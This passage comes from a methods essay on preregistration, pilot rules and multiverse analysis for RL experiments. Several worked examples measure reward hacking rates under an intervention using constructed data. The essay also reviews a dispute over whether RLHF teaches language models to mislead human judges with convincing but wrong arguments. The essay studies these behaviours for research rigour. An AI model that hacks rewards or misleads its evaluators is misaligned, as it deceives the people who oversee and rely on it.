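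The fourteenth run was a pilot that Sakib finished before the freeze but still counted as seed 0 of the shared-fault arm under tool faults. Sakib disclosed this in the registration. According to Sakib, the decision rules were in place before the pilot finished, but the threshold for a secondary measure was set after the pilot's learning curve was known. Without seed 0, the average would be 0.0285 and the criterion would still have failed.

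The pilot also led to the only amendment. Sakib had planned to measure the noise in the updates at five checkpoints of the pilot run, but the program had kept only two. The amendment added a second run with all its checkpoints kept and changed the noise calculation. Sakib wrote it after seeing the pilot's results but before the other training runs or any noise measurements. It did not affect the learning criteria.

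Sakib lists several departures from the plan. The registration assigned each condition to one hardware provider, but the runs with wrong grades ran on two. Sakib had looked at results on the final test tasks before the freeze. One clause about final success could be read in two ways, so the paper reports both. The log of deviations has gaps, and Sakib does not claim that it is complete.

### Reporting departures from the plan

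*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested the prediction that telling language models to reason at length makes them worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Bogdan would treat the prediction as confirmed only if the analysis gave a probability above 95% that reasoning hurt more on these questions than on ordinary ones, and if accuracy on them fell by more than 6 points. A clear effect in the opposite direction, or a clear effect with a fall of less than 3 points, would count as falsification, and anything in between as inconclusive. Accuracy fell by an estimated 17.3 points, so the prediction passed. The paper also lists deviations from the preregistration, separating changes made before data collection from those disclosed only in the paper.

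Bogdan amended the preregistration twice before collecting the main data. One amendment added two models. The other changed the main explanatory variable from the number of reasoning steps a model wrote to the length Bogdan requested. With the original variable, the effect has the opposite sign. There was a good reason for the change, since a model may write more when it finds a question hard, whereas the experimenter assigns the requested length. Readers can weigh that reason only because Bogdan reports both the amendment and the original analysis.

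Bogdan first reported three further changes in the paper: sorting questions by category instead of by a continuous score, replacing expert ratings with automatic scoring, and running the statistical program for longer. Bogdan writes that none of these altered the hypothesis or the decision rule. But automatic scoring changed what counted as a correct answer, so the confirmed result is about recognising unanswerable questions, not the general quality of the answers.

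A short table can make such changes easy to find. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, lists each registered analysis beside the one the researchers ran. It discloses that 540 of 785 scores in one set came from a pilot, although the registration excluded pilot data. For one hypothesis, it gives results under both the registered method and the one used, so readers can see whether the departure mattered. Five of six models met the criterion under the registered method.

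### Letting a pilot decide by rules written beforehand

Teams often cannot decide everything at the start, because they don't yet know how hard the task is or when hacking begins. Vaccaro's template therefore has a staged option, in which the team registers what it will do for each possible pilot result. For example, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if it is above 90%, they switch to harder questions from a backup set.

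*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an RL study of automatically discovered rewards, fixed its design in stages. First, a registered rule selected tasks by how well standard methods learned them, keeping three and rejecting two as too easy and two as too hard. The researchers then froze the search settings and every later test and seed before starting the search. The selection rule set no minimum for how well standard methods had to learn a training task, so it kept one that they barely learned. The researchers followed the rule anyway and reported the flaw.

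A pilot can also decide whether the main experiment takes place. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) compared two set-ups of a slimmed-down language model. The final test would go ahead only if the new set-up scored higher on average on 64 pilot problems. To pass the final test, it had to lead by at least 2 points on 130 new problems, with an interval entirely above zero. It led by 9.2 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 15.4. Because the final test counted only new problems, a lucky pilot could not have inflated its result.

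A preregistration should also state what the researchers will conclude if a planned later stage never runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* registered a rule for reaching a verdict from eight comparisons, the last four of which would run only under certain conditions. If those four did not run, the researchers would describe the first four but call the hypothesis formally inconclusive, rather than adapt the rule to fewer comparisons.

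The team in the constructed example could run its pilot in the baseline arm only, so that the pilot could not reveal whether the intervention seemed to work. It might preregister that if the hack rate averages below 20% over steps 301 to 400, every run in the main experiment will train for 800 steps and the metric window will move to steps 701 to 800. With so little hacking at step 400, even a perfect intervention could achieve only a small reduction. The team would then train new baseline runs for the main comparison.

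## Does preregistration make results more trustworthy?

A plan like the sample registration takes time to write and limits what the team can do later, so it should bring some benefit. Researchers in other fields have compared preregistered studies with ordinary ones, and their evidence suggests that detailed plans leave less room for choices after the fact. It does not settle whether preregistered results are more often true, because nobody knows the true answers to the questions studied. There seems to be no such comparison for RL experiments.

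### Comparisons in psychology

If flexible analysis produces many false positives, preregistered studies should report fewer statistically significant results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) describes three earlier comparisons that found this. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared preregistered articles with 900 articles drawn at random from 90 journals. Scheel and colleagues looked only at registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the article before the researchers collect data. Toth and colleagues mostly took their non-preregistered studies from the same papers or journal issues as the preregistered ones.

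A more recent review, *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, covers 515 studies that looked for links between brain measurements and psychological variables. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration.

| Comparison | Preregistered studies included | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | registered reports and others | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
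| Toth and colleagues | registered reports and others | 48% | 66% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | any that mentioned a preregistration | 81% | 97% |

(For the brain studies, the figures are the share of studies with at least one significant link.)

The first three rows are hard to interpret because journals accept registered reports before the results exist, and so cannot reject them for negative results. Part of the gap may therefore come from what journals publish rather than how researchers analyse their data.

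Critics of preregistration cite a comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, which excluded registered reports. The researchers matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for preregistration with 193 that were not preregistered. For each match, they chose the first suitable article from the same year in a database's list of related papers, which is based on shared references. They had predicted that the preregistered studies would have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis, and they took no longer to publish.

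This is a better design than a comparison with random articles, but it does not show that preregistration fails to prevent false positives. Larger samples detect more real effects, which can offset a fall in false positives and leave the share of positive results unchanged. Suppose that half of all tested hypotheses are true. Ordinary studies detect 50% of the real effects and have a false-positive rate of 15%, while preregistered studies detect 60% and have a false-positive rate of 5%. Both groups would then report positive results for 32.5% of their hypotheses, but 23% of the ordinary studies' positive results would be false, compared with 8% of the preregistered studies'.

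Van den Akker and colleagues also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they used the first result that matched each registered hypothesis. For non-preregistered studies, they used every result except exploratory ones and checks on the method. It is hard to say which group this favoured.

### Detailed plans and vague ones

A preregistration can only restrict the choices it mentions. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) compared 53 randomly chosen registrations from each of two formats on the Open Science Framework. One format was a structured form with 26 questions and detailed instructions, and the other gave little guidance on what to include. Two people scored each registration on 29 common choices. A score of 0 meant that the choice was left completely open, and a 3 meant that the registration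 fixed it exactly and explicitly stated that the researchers would do nothing else.

On this scale, an RL team that registered "hack rate late in training" would probably score 1 for its metric window. Registering "the mean over steps 301 to 400" would score 2, and adding that no other window will count would score 3.

The structured registrations scored higher, with a Cliff's delta of 0.49. In a random pair with one registration of each kind, the structured one is 49 percentage points more likely to score higher than to score lower. Both formats still left some choices open. The scorers agreed on how many hypotheses a registration contained only 14% of the time, which means many researchers had not made clear what they were testing.

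The form may not explain the whole effect. Researchers who used it were competing for one of 1,000 prizes of $1,000, and the organisers checked every entry for completeness. The prize, the check and the kind of people who enter such a contest could all have contributed.

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, reviews further evidence that detail matters. Brodeur and colleagues studied randomised economics experiments and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. But Van Drimmelen and colleagues, who observed a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands, found that the researchers made some decisions without considering alternatives. Researchers can't preregister a choice they don't know they are making, and an RL team could easily overlook how its program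 divides training batches, which Feng and colleagues found can change the course of a whole run.

### Do careful researchers simply preregister more?

The 2026 preprint *Preregistration Works* scored animal studies against a checklist of ten things that every such article should report. The 22 preregistered papers averaged 0.794 out of 1, compared with 0.637 for 13 papers by the same authors without preregistration and 0.593 for 20 papers from the same journals. The preregistered papers also had a lower risk of bias.

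Mody, Zahara and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Preregistration Works*, object that this evidence does not support the paper's title, because teams that choose to preregister may already work more openly and the samples are small. The comparison with the same authors' other papers partly answers the first objection, since those papers scored lower too. But there were only 13 of them, and a team may preregister the studies it takes most care over. Reporting standards may also have improved between one paper and the next.

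Mody and colleagues also found inconsistencies between protocol and paper in 28.2% of the items they checked, and that researchers justified only 3.4% of their deviations from their plans. A good checklist score means only that an article describes its methods well, so its result could still be wrong.

RL researchers could test preregistration more directly than psychologists can. A laboratory could randomly choose which of its experiments to preregister, so that the preregistered ones would not tend to come from more careful teams. It could then repeat every experiment with new seeds and see which group's effects shrank more. This would be expensive, but the repeated experiments would be useful in themselves.

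### The case for machine learning

Machine learning researchers already guard against fooling themselves by setting aside a test set, a group of examples that they use only once, to evaluate the finished model. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this is not enough because researchers can still choose which problem to solve. One of their examples is predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was right nearly 100% of the time, mainly because few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of shares from the same data explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first result.

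Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the success metric and the baselines. After training but before testing, they record the finished model, any changes to the earlier answers, and whether they have already looked at the test data. An RL team could likewise fix the behaviour, the metric window and the baseline before tuning an intervention, then freeze the intervention before the main comparison.

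Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students in individual 90-minute sessions. Each student filled it in, built a model that predicted depression in teenagers from survey answers, and then gave an interview. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one option. One registered a way of filling in missing answers, later decided that another was better, but kept to the plan. All but one saw benefits in preregistering. Yet when asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. The study shows that the form can make people think about their choices, but with six volunteers and no comparison group, it cannot show that their results became more accurate.

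Researchers who test statistical methods on simulated data must choose how to generate the data, which methods to compare and which performance measures to use (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026, *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*). Teams running RL experiments make similar choices, and they too build the environment they test in.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 on what the organisers called preregistration and other fields call registered reports. Hofman and colleagues note that registered reports are harder to arrange than time-stamped plans because every proposal needs qualified reviewers. They describe the format of the workshops but give no evidence on whether the resulting papers were more reliable.

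### Which objections apply when runs are expensive?

Vaccaro answers six objections to preregistering experiments on already trained models. Some of the answers change when each data point is a training run that takes hours on several processors.

Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, since it lets researchers keep trying until something works. Vaccaro compares this to meta-analysis, in which researchers combine published studies that they can re-analyse endlessly for free, and for which registration is now widely accepted. In RL, this argument matters less for new runs than for finished ones, which can be re-analysed for free much like published studies.

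Researchers can also explore first and register only the version that worked. Vaccaro proposes making them disclose their pilot history, which doesn't stop anyone from lying but makes a lie riskier. This proposal is stronger for RL because a training run normally leaves a record in the computing cluster's job log and often on a bill, so a team can publish a list of everything it launched. But reanalyzing logs from old runs leaves no such record, so the team should register its analysis before the runs produce any results.

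Critics also complain that any single plan is arbitrary. Vaccaro, whose simulation covered 2,430 specifications, accepts this but points out that researchers can register a whole set of specifications and a rule for combining them. RL teams can do this for analyses but seldom for training. Testing three models at three KL penalty strengths, with two arms and five seeds per arm, would already take 90 runs. A typical registration will therefore cover one or two training set-ups, and the result may not hold for others.

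Some researchers worry that preregistration favours significance tests over estimates. Vaccaro replies that a plan can just as well specify an estimate with an interval, and with few seeds this is often the better choice.

In principle, fixed plans need not stifle discovery, because researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the findings as exploratory. Vaccaro adds that a surprising finding becomes more credible if a preregistered follow-up confirms it. In RL, the follow-up may take as much compute as the original experiment, so researchers will never run one for many surprising findings. Those findings must keep the exploratory label permanently, including in the abstract.

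Publishing the code doesn't replace preregistration, although many machine learning researchers think it is enough because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro argues that the code reproduces only the analysis the researchers chose to publish, so busy reviewers have to look for the alternatives themselves. The case for relying on code is even weaker in RL, because reruns are expensive and can give different results on another type of processor. Publishing the full logs of every run would help more, but readers still couldn't tell which analysis the team had planned.

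When runs are expensive, preregistration is also useful for a reason that has little to do with false positives. *Why I like preregistration and its not about p hacking* (2025) recommends it because it makes researchers imagine a possible world in detail, simulate data from it and try their analysis on the result. An RL team could simulate the example in which an intervention delays hacking by 80 steps. An analysis that measured only the final checkpoint would find no effect. Learning this from simulated data takes far less compute than learning it from twelve finished runs.

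### Incentives stay the same

Maziarz accepts that a complete plan stops researchers from changing their analysis after seeing the results, but argues that a field would still accumulate contradictory results even if every team followed its plan exactly. Journals would still reward novelty, and results would still depend on small differences in design. Teams working on the same question would therefore have a reason to register whichever design seems most likely to give a new and publishable answer, a practice Maziarz calls pre-hacking.

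This could easily happen in RL safety. In the delay example, the hack rate was 67 points lower at step 250 but no lower at step 400. A team that understood its intervention well could register step 250 and report a large reduction without breaking any rule. It could also register a weak baseline, or an environment whose exploit is unusually easy for a monitor to detect.

But pre-hacking works only for results that a team can predict. Nobody can know in advance which seeds will be lucky, and luck is the main problem with three to ten runs. Preregistration therefore removes a large source of error, even if it leaves the choice of design open to abuse. When the plan includes the design, readers can judge it and ask why the team chose step 250. A shared benchmark with a fixed baseline and metric window would leave teams fewer such choices. Maziarz's suggestions include analysing the data in many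 ways and testing interventions whose effects are large enough to survive changes in design.

### When an unplanned finding becomes the main result

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) is a test case for how to treat a discovery that nobody preregistered. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive. Using only prompts and no RL training, Fukui instructed some or all of the agents to refuse harmful acts and protect others. Fukui then measured "collective pathology", a score that rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. Giving more agents the safety instruction lowered this score in English but raised it in Japanese, an increase Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

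A later study tested a remedy, an instruction to address individuals by name instead of the whole group. Fukui registered the hypotheses and ran 120 simulations in the first phase. None of the hypotheses was fully supported. The agents used names more often in Japanese but not in English, and collective pathology rose slightly instead of falling.

Fukui's main conclusion came from another score, "dissociation", which rises with private monologue and protective speech and falls with sexual content. In Japanese, the score was 1.12 with the remedy and −0.21 with the safety instruction alone. Fukui had not predicted this in any registered hypothesis, but presents it as the study's most important result and as evidence that the remedy itself did harm.

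There is nothing wrong with reporting such a finding or building a paper around it. Fukui reports the failed hypotheses and states that the finding was unexpected. The dissociation score was also not invented to fit these results, since Fukui had registered a prediction about it in another study. But a surprising finding deserves less confidence when an experiment has many measures, because each one is another chance for a surprise. If an RL team logs 20 independent measures and its intervention affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly at .05. A p-value for the most striking measure does not account for the other 19.

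An unplanned result therefore needs new data before anyone treats it as established. For example, Fukui's Japanese backfire came from an exploratory study with no preregistration, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. When Fukui tested two other models, neither showed the backfire. That test was imperfect, because the safety instruction did not reliably increase protective speech in those models. The dissociation score also could not be compared across models, because one of them produced almost no private monologue in Japanese.

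### Exploring freely, then confirming

A team that doesn't yet know what to predict can explore without a plan and register only the final test, as long as that test uses none of the exploratory runs. Suppose the team tries ten versions of an intervention, with three runs each, and compares them all with the same baseline runs. If no version has any effect and the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the best one will appear to lower the hack rate by about 9 points on average. If the team then freezes that version and retrains it and the baseline with new seeds, the expected reduction in the new runs is zero.

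This works only if the final test excludes the earlier data. Fukui registered the hypotheses of a 16-language study after analysing its first stage, which made up about 40% of the planned simulations. The main test used the simulations from both stages, so the first-stage data helped to confirm hypotheses that Fukui had written after seeing that data. Analysing the second stage separately would have avoided this.

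The team in the constructed example could have used its queued seeds for a confirmatory test. After seeing the 18.7-point reduction in seeds 1 to 3, it could have registered the late window and a paired test, then applied them only to seeds 4 to 6. In those seeds, the hack rate was 4.7 points higher with the intervention. The team would have had to report that the effect did not reappear, but this result would not have disproved the effect. The 95% interval runs from a 44-point increase to a 35-point reduction, so three new pairs are too few to settle the question.

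Anthropic has used a similar approach with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that run alignment experiments. The agents tried many methods, and the best ones were checked on benchmarks that had been kept out of the search. This guards against methods that work only on the tasks used to develop them, a serious risk when agents can try far more ideas than people would.

Held-out benchmarks and fresh seeds protect against different errors. Suppose agents train 100 models and select the one that hacks least. A held-out benchmark may correctly show that this model rarely hacks, even if the method that produced it usually fails and this run was lucky. That is enough for a developer who will release only that model, but one who plans to use the method again also needs to retrain with new seeds and run the held-out benchmark on the resulting models.

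A held-out test also loses its value if the search uses it repeatedly. Half of the students in Hofman and colleagues' study were ready to reuse the test after one disappointing result, and an automated system could do so hundreds of times. The team should therefore keep the test where the agents cannot access it and record every use.

Confirmation doesn't have to take many runs if the search has produced one strong candidate. If the standard deviation across runs is 10 points, five new runs per arm would usually be enough to detect a 20-point reduction, but even ten per arm would miss a 10-point reduction nearly half the time. A team that hopes to confirm a small effect should reserve most of its compute for the final test before it starts exploring.

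## What does a multiverse analysis add?

A preregistration commits a team to one analysis, but readers still can't tell what another reasonable analysis would have found. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares analysis choices to a tree with a different result at each leaf, and points out that a preregistered study covers only one leaf. In a multiverse analysis, the team lists its choices, runs every combination it could defend, and reports all the results. Each complete combination is called a specification.

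### From one analysis to all of them

Psychologists and statisticians, including Gelman, introduced multiverse analysis in 2016. They reanalysed two studies of whether fertility affects women's religious and political views. The first reported that when fertile, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

The group looked for reasonable alternatives to the original researchers' choices, and took many of them from those researchers' own papers. They found five ways to sort women into high and low fertility, two ways to estimate when the next cycle would begin, three ways to decide who was single, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but 60 were inconsistent. Only seven of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

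In the second, larger study, 88 of 210 specifications gave significant results for religiosity. Most of those that counted women dating one partner as being in a relationship, out of all 210, did not. The multiverse analysis showed that much of the disagreement came from one ambiguous answer option in the questionnaire, which a future study could reword.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a standard chart and a statistical test in *Specification Curve* (2015). The chart shows the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one for the choices that produced it. They tried the method on a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They varied choices such as which storms to include, how to measure femininity and which regression to use, and arrived at 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death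 to 12 more, and 37 of the 1,728 estimates were significant.

Specifications that share data tend to agree, so 37 significant specifications out of 1,728 are hard to judge by eye. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. Shuffling breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else as it was. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled sets, so the joint p-value is 0.85.

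In the real data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates were in the predicted direction, but agreement that strong was also fairly common in the shuffled sets (p = 0.16). By contrast, the claim that employers call back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names held up well. All 90 specifications showed an effect in that direction, 85 were significant, and the joint p-value for that count was below 0.002.

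The joint test also requires analysts to choose how to summarise all the specifications in one number. Simonsohn and colleagues also tested whether applicants with Black names gained less from a better CV. The joint p-value was 0.03 when they used the median estimate and 0.16 when they used the number of significant specifications. A team therefore has to pick one summary in advance or report the results for all of them.

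The joint test can work even when the individual tests are unreliable. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) reports a simulation that applied an unsuitable regression to data with no real effect. Each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, but the joint test, which resampled the data, did so only about 5% of the time.

### Eight analyses of the constructed data

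The constructed data allow eight analyses, which combine two metric windows, three or six seeds, and a paired or equal-variance t-test. A negative effect means less hacking with the intervention.

Constructed data: all eight analyses

| Window | Seeds | Effect (points) | p, paired | p, equal-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 steps | 1 to 3 | −18.7 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| Last 100 steps | 1 to 6 | −7.0 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
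| Whole run | 1 to 3 | −4.0 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole run | 1 to 6 | −0.2 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Only one of the eight analyses is significant at .05, and it is the one a team hoping for a positive result would be most tempted to report. The table also shows how each choice affects the result. Averaged over the other choices, the reduction is about 11 points larger in the late window than over the whole run, and about 8 points larger with three seeds than with six. The choice of test changes the p-value but not the estimate.

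To test the eight analyses jointly, we can swap the labels "baseline" and "intervention" within each seed. Six seeds give 2⁶ = 64 possible labelings, few enough to run all eight analyses on each. The table below shows how many of the 64 give a result at least as extreme, in either direction, as the real labels.

| Result with the real labels | Labellings at least as extreme | Joint p-value |
|---|---|---|
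| Median effect of −5.5 points | 18 of 64 | 0.28 |
| All eight effects in the same direction | 28 of 64 | 0.44 |
| At least one analysis significant at .05 | 24 of 64 | 0.38 |

The hack rate was lower with the intervention in all eight analyses, but when the labels are assigned arbitrarily, all eight still agree nearly half the time. With arbitrary labels, at least one analysis is also significant more than a third of the time, which is roughly the false-positive rate of a team that tries all eight and reports the best.

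### Which analyses belong in the set?

The eight analyses show what a team could have reported, but they are not equally good answers. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) call an analysis defensible if a researcher could justify it to reviewers as the only one in the paper. They call two defensible analyses equivalent if both also measure the same thing, or estimate it about equally well, so that choosing between them is arbitrary.

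Stopping at three seeds fails the first requirement once all six have finished. The six-seed analysis is more precise and includes the same three seeds plus three more that the team planned from the start, so there is no good reason to leave those out. Unlike a choice between two sound tests, which can be arbitrary, the decision to stop at three may depend on whether the first three look good. A three-seed report labelled as interim would be honest while the other runs were still queued, but the six-seed result replaces it once they finish.

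Removing the three-seed rows leaves four analyses, none of them significant. The joint p-value for their median effect of −3.6 points is 34/64, or 0.53. With those early results included, the joint p-value was 0.28.

Both windows are defensible, but they answer different questions, as the delay example showed. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn that a multiverse that mixes questions exaggerates the uncertainty about any one of them. They cite a reanalysis of a published multiverse in which much of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once the researchers had fixed a precise question.

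For each window, then, the constructed data have only one estimate and two p-values. Many RL experiments with a clear question will have a similarly small multiverse. Mixing the windows is still useful for criticism. A reader who suspects that a team chose the late window after seeing the curves wants to know what the other window would have given, even if it answers a different question. Rohrer and colleagues consider criticism the original purpose of the method.

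### Reanalysing saved runs and training new ones

All eight analyses reuse finished runs, either all twelve or the six from seeds 1 to 3, and each takes less than a second to compute. A team that has saved its logs can vary the window, the test and the treatment of crashed runs without any new training. If it has also saved the model's responses, it can apply a second definition of a hack with little extra work.

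A multiverse analysis can change a conclusion even when it varies only the evaluation. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson and Pfisterer, 2023) applied the method to the fairness of models that predict who has public health insurance. It varied decisions about model design and evaluation, and calculated fairness and accuracy for each combination. The same model could get vastly different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated.

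Changing the model, the learning rate or the strength of a KL penalty requires new training runs and tests whether the intervention works under other conditions, whereas a reanalysis tests whether the conclusion about the existing runs depends on how the team processed them. A team that reports that a result "held across 40 specifications" should make clear how many came from new runs.

A simulation by Vaccaro varies both the experiment and the analysis. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number seen earlier pull an estimate towards it. Vaccaro crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis, so the resulting 2,430 specifications are 1,215 different experiments,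 each analysed in two ways.

Vaccaro scored each specification on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could create what Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness" by picking three models from different companies that all happened to show anchoring and presenting them as a robustness check.

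The wide range rules out a general statement about language models based on a handful of hand-picked settings, but it may still be possible to know whether a particular model shows anchoring. Some models may show it and others not, or it may depend on the question. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about anchoring itself.

Training a model 1,215 times takes far more compute than prompting a finished model 1,215 ways. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) therefore train at a sample of settings and fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results. The Gaussian process predicts the outcome at untried settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The researchers then train at the settings they expect to reduce the total uncertainty most, and repeat. The aim is to map outcomes across the whole range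 of settings, rather than to find the best setting as in ordinary tuning.

Bell and colleagues first applied multiverse analysis to a dispute about optimizers, the rules that update a model's weights during training. Earlier work had found that SGD with momentum, a simple optimizer, beat the popular Adam at image classification. Others had replied that the advantage disappeared if one also tuned epsilon, a minor Adam setting. Bell and colleagues varied epsilon and the learning rate together. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates, but Adam did better at rates below about 0.001. The learning rate explained almost all of the variation in the performance gap, and epsilon almost none.

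Their second case was the claim that training on larger batches makes models generalise worse. Over 224 training runs, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and the pattern was similar for three types of model on two data sets. However, the formal evidence that the two settings interact was weak, with a Bayes factor of 0.58 (1 would favour neither side). The analysis also left out the 124 runs that failed or did not fit their training data closely enough. That exclusion is defensible, but a multiverse could vary it too.

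An RL team that can afford only a dozen pairs of runs could still borrow the idea of spreading them over several settings. Suppose that each arm has a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, that matched runs are uncorrelated, and that the true effect of the intervention varies between settings with a standard deviation of 8 points. The difference within one pair then has a variance of 200. If the team trains one pair at each of 12 randomly chosen settings, the standard error for the average effect across settings is

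√((200 + 64)/12) = 4.7 points.

If the team runs all 12 pairs at one setting, the standard error is √(200/12), or 4.1 points, for that setting's result, but √(200/12 + 64), or 9.0 points, when the result is used to estimate the average across settings. Spreading the pairs across settings estimates that average more precisely, but with one pair per setting, the team can't tell whether a poor result came from the setting or the seed.

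### A defensible alternative or an error?

A multiverse analysis should include reasonable choices and exclude mistakes. The two can be hard to tell apart, as a dispute about a well-known safety result shows.

The 2025 conference paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward model that predicts which answers people will approve of. The paper reported that standard RLHF training unintentionally made models better at convincing people but no more correct. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

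*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reported on a review of the code, which had cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88% of examples to lack enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the story at all. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right, so training could reward only arguments that sounded good.

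The reviewers repeated the training for one of the paper's settings. With roughly the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. They then gave both models the story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original paper it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

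They also ran Llama 3.1 with the short stories and the uninformed reward model put back.

| Model | Story | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | cut short, hidden from the reward model | about 50% | yes |
| Llama 3.1 with other changes | cut short, hidden from the reward model | near chance | no |
| Llama 3.1 with other changes | given to both models | 72% | no |

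The rows differ in two ways that call for different treatment, so it would be misleading to report that the effect appeared in one specification out of three. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are both reasonable models to test, so a finding that depends on which one the researchers used is fragile, and a multiverse is the right way to show it. Hiding the story is not a reasonable alternative if the question is what standard RLHF does, because no developer who wanted correct answers would choose it. A team that finds such an error should correct it and withdraw the old estimate rather than average it with the new one.

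The original paper's first author disagreed that it was an error, replying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The reviewers answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. If the researchers had meant to study judges who lack key information, the set-up would be legitimate, but the result would be about that situation and not about RLHF in general. Researchers therefore have to write down their question before they list any options.

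The ICLR Blogposts team's re-examination covered only one setting and did not repeat the experiment with human judges. The team could train only one model at a time, and each took eight processors about three days. It did not separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of reasoning before answering. The team does not dispute that optimising for human approval can teach models to mislead people. The case against the original set-up rests mainly on the code, which anyone can check without training a model.

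### Agreement among analyses of the same runs

A multiverse analysis can't make up for a small number of runs. In the constructed data, all four three-seed analyses show less hacking with the intervention. But in seeds 4 to 6, the hack rate with the intervention was higher than without it, by 4.7 points in the late window and 3.7 points over the whole run. The first four analyses agreed because they used the same three seeds, so any luck in those seeds affected all of them.

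A joint test has the same problem. With three matched seeds, its p-value still can't go below 0.25, however many specifications the team adds.

The choices that matter in one dataset may not matter in new data. In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) built multiverses for 211 samples from psychology experiments that many laboratories had repeated with the same protocol. The same choice could raise the estimate in one laboratory and lower it in another. This also happens in the constructed data, where using the late window instead of the whole run makes the reduction 14.7 points larger in seeds 1 to 3 but 1.0 point smaller in seeds 4 to 6.

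Readers also tend to treat the most frequent result as the most probable one, which Rohrer and colleagues describe as an "illusion of probability". The frequencies depend on which analyses the team chose to include. One of the eight analyses of the constructed data is significant. Adding Welch's test would change that proportion to one in twelve, and dropping the paired test would change it to one in four, even though the data would be the same.

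A team can bias a multiverse analysis by padding the list of analyses with near-duplicates of a favourable one, or by leaving out options that it expects to go badly. Researchers can also sincerely disagree about what belongs on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe a pair of researchers who ran a large specification curve on teenagers' use of digital technology and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Critics ran their own curve on the same data sets and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

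One way to address this is to let other people choose the analyses. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from 100 published studies to independent analysts, at least five per study, and asked each for the single analysis they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. The estimates agreed less well than the conclusions, with 34% within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

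Analysts chosen this way produce only analyses that somebody would use. But five people may miss options that a systematic list would include, and these analysts could see the published study, which may have influenced their choices. For an RL experiment, a team could send its plan and some simulated logs to three colleagues and ask how they would analyse the logs.

### Registering a multiverse in advance

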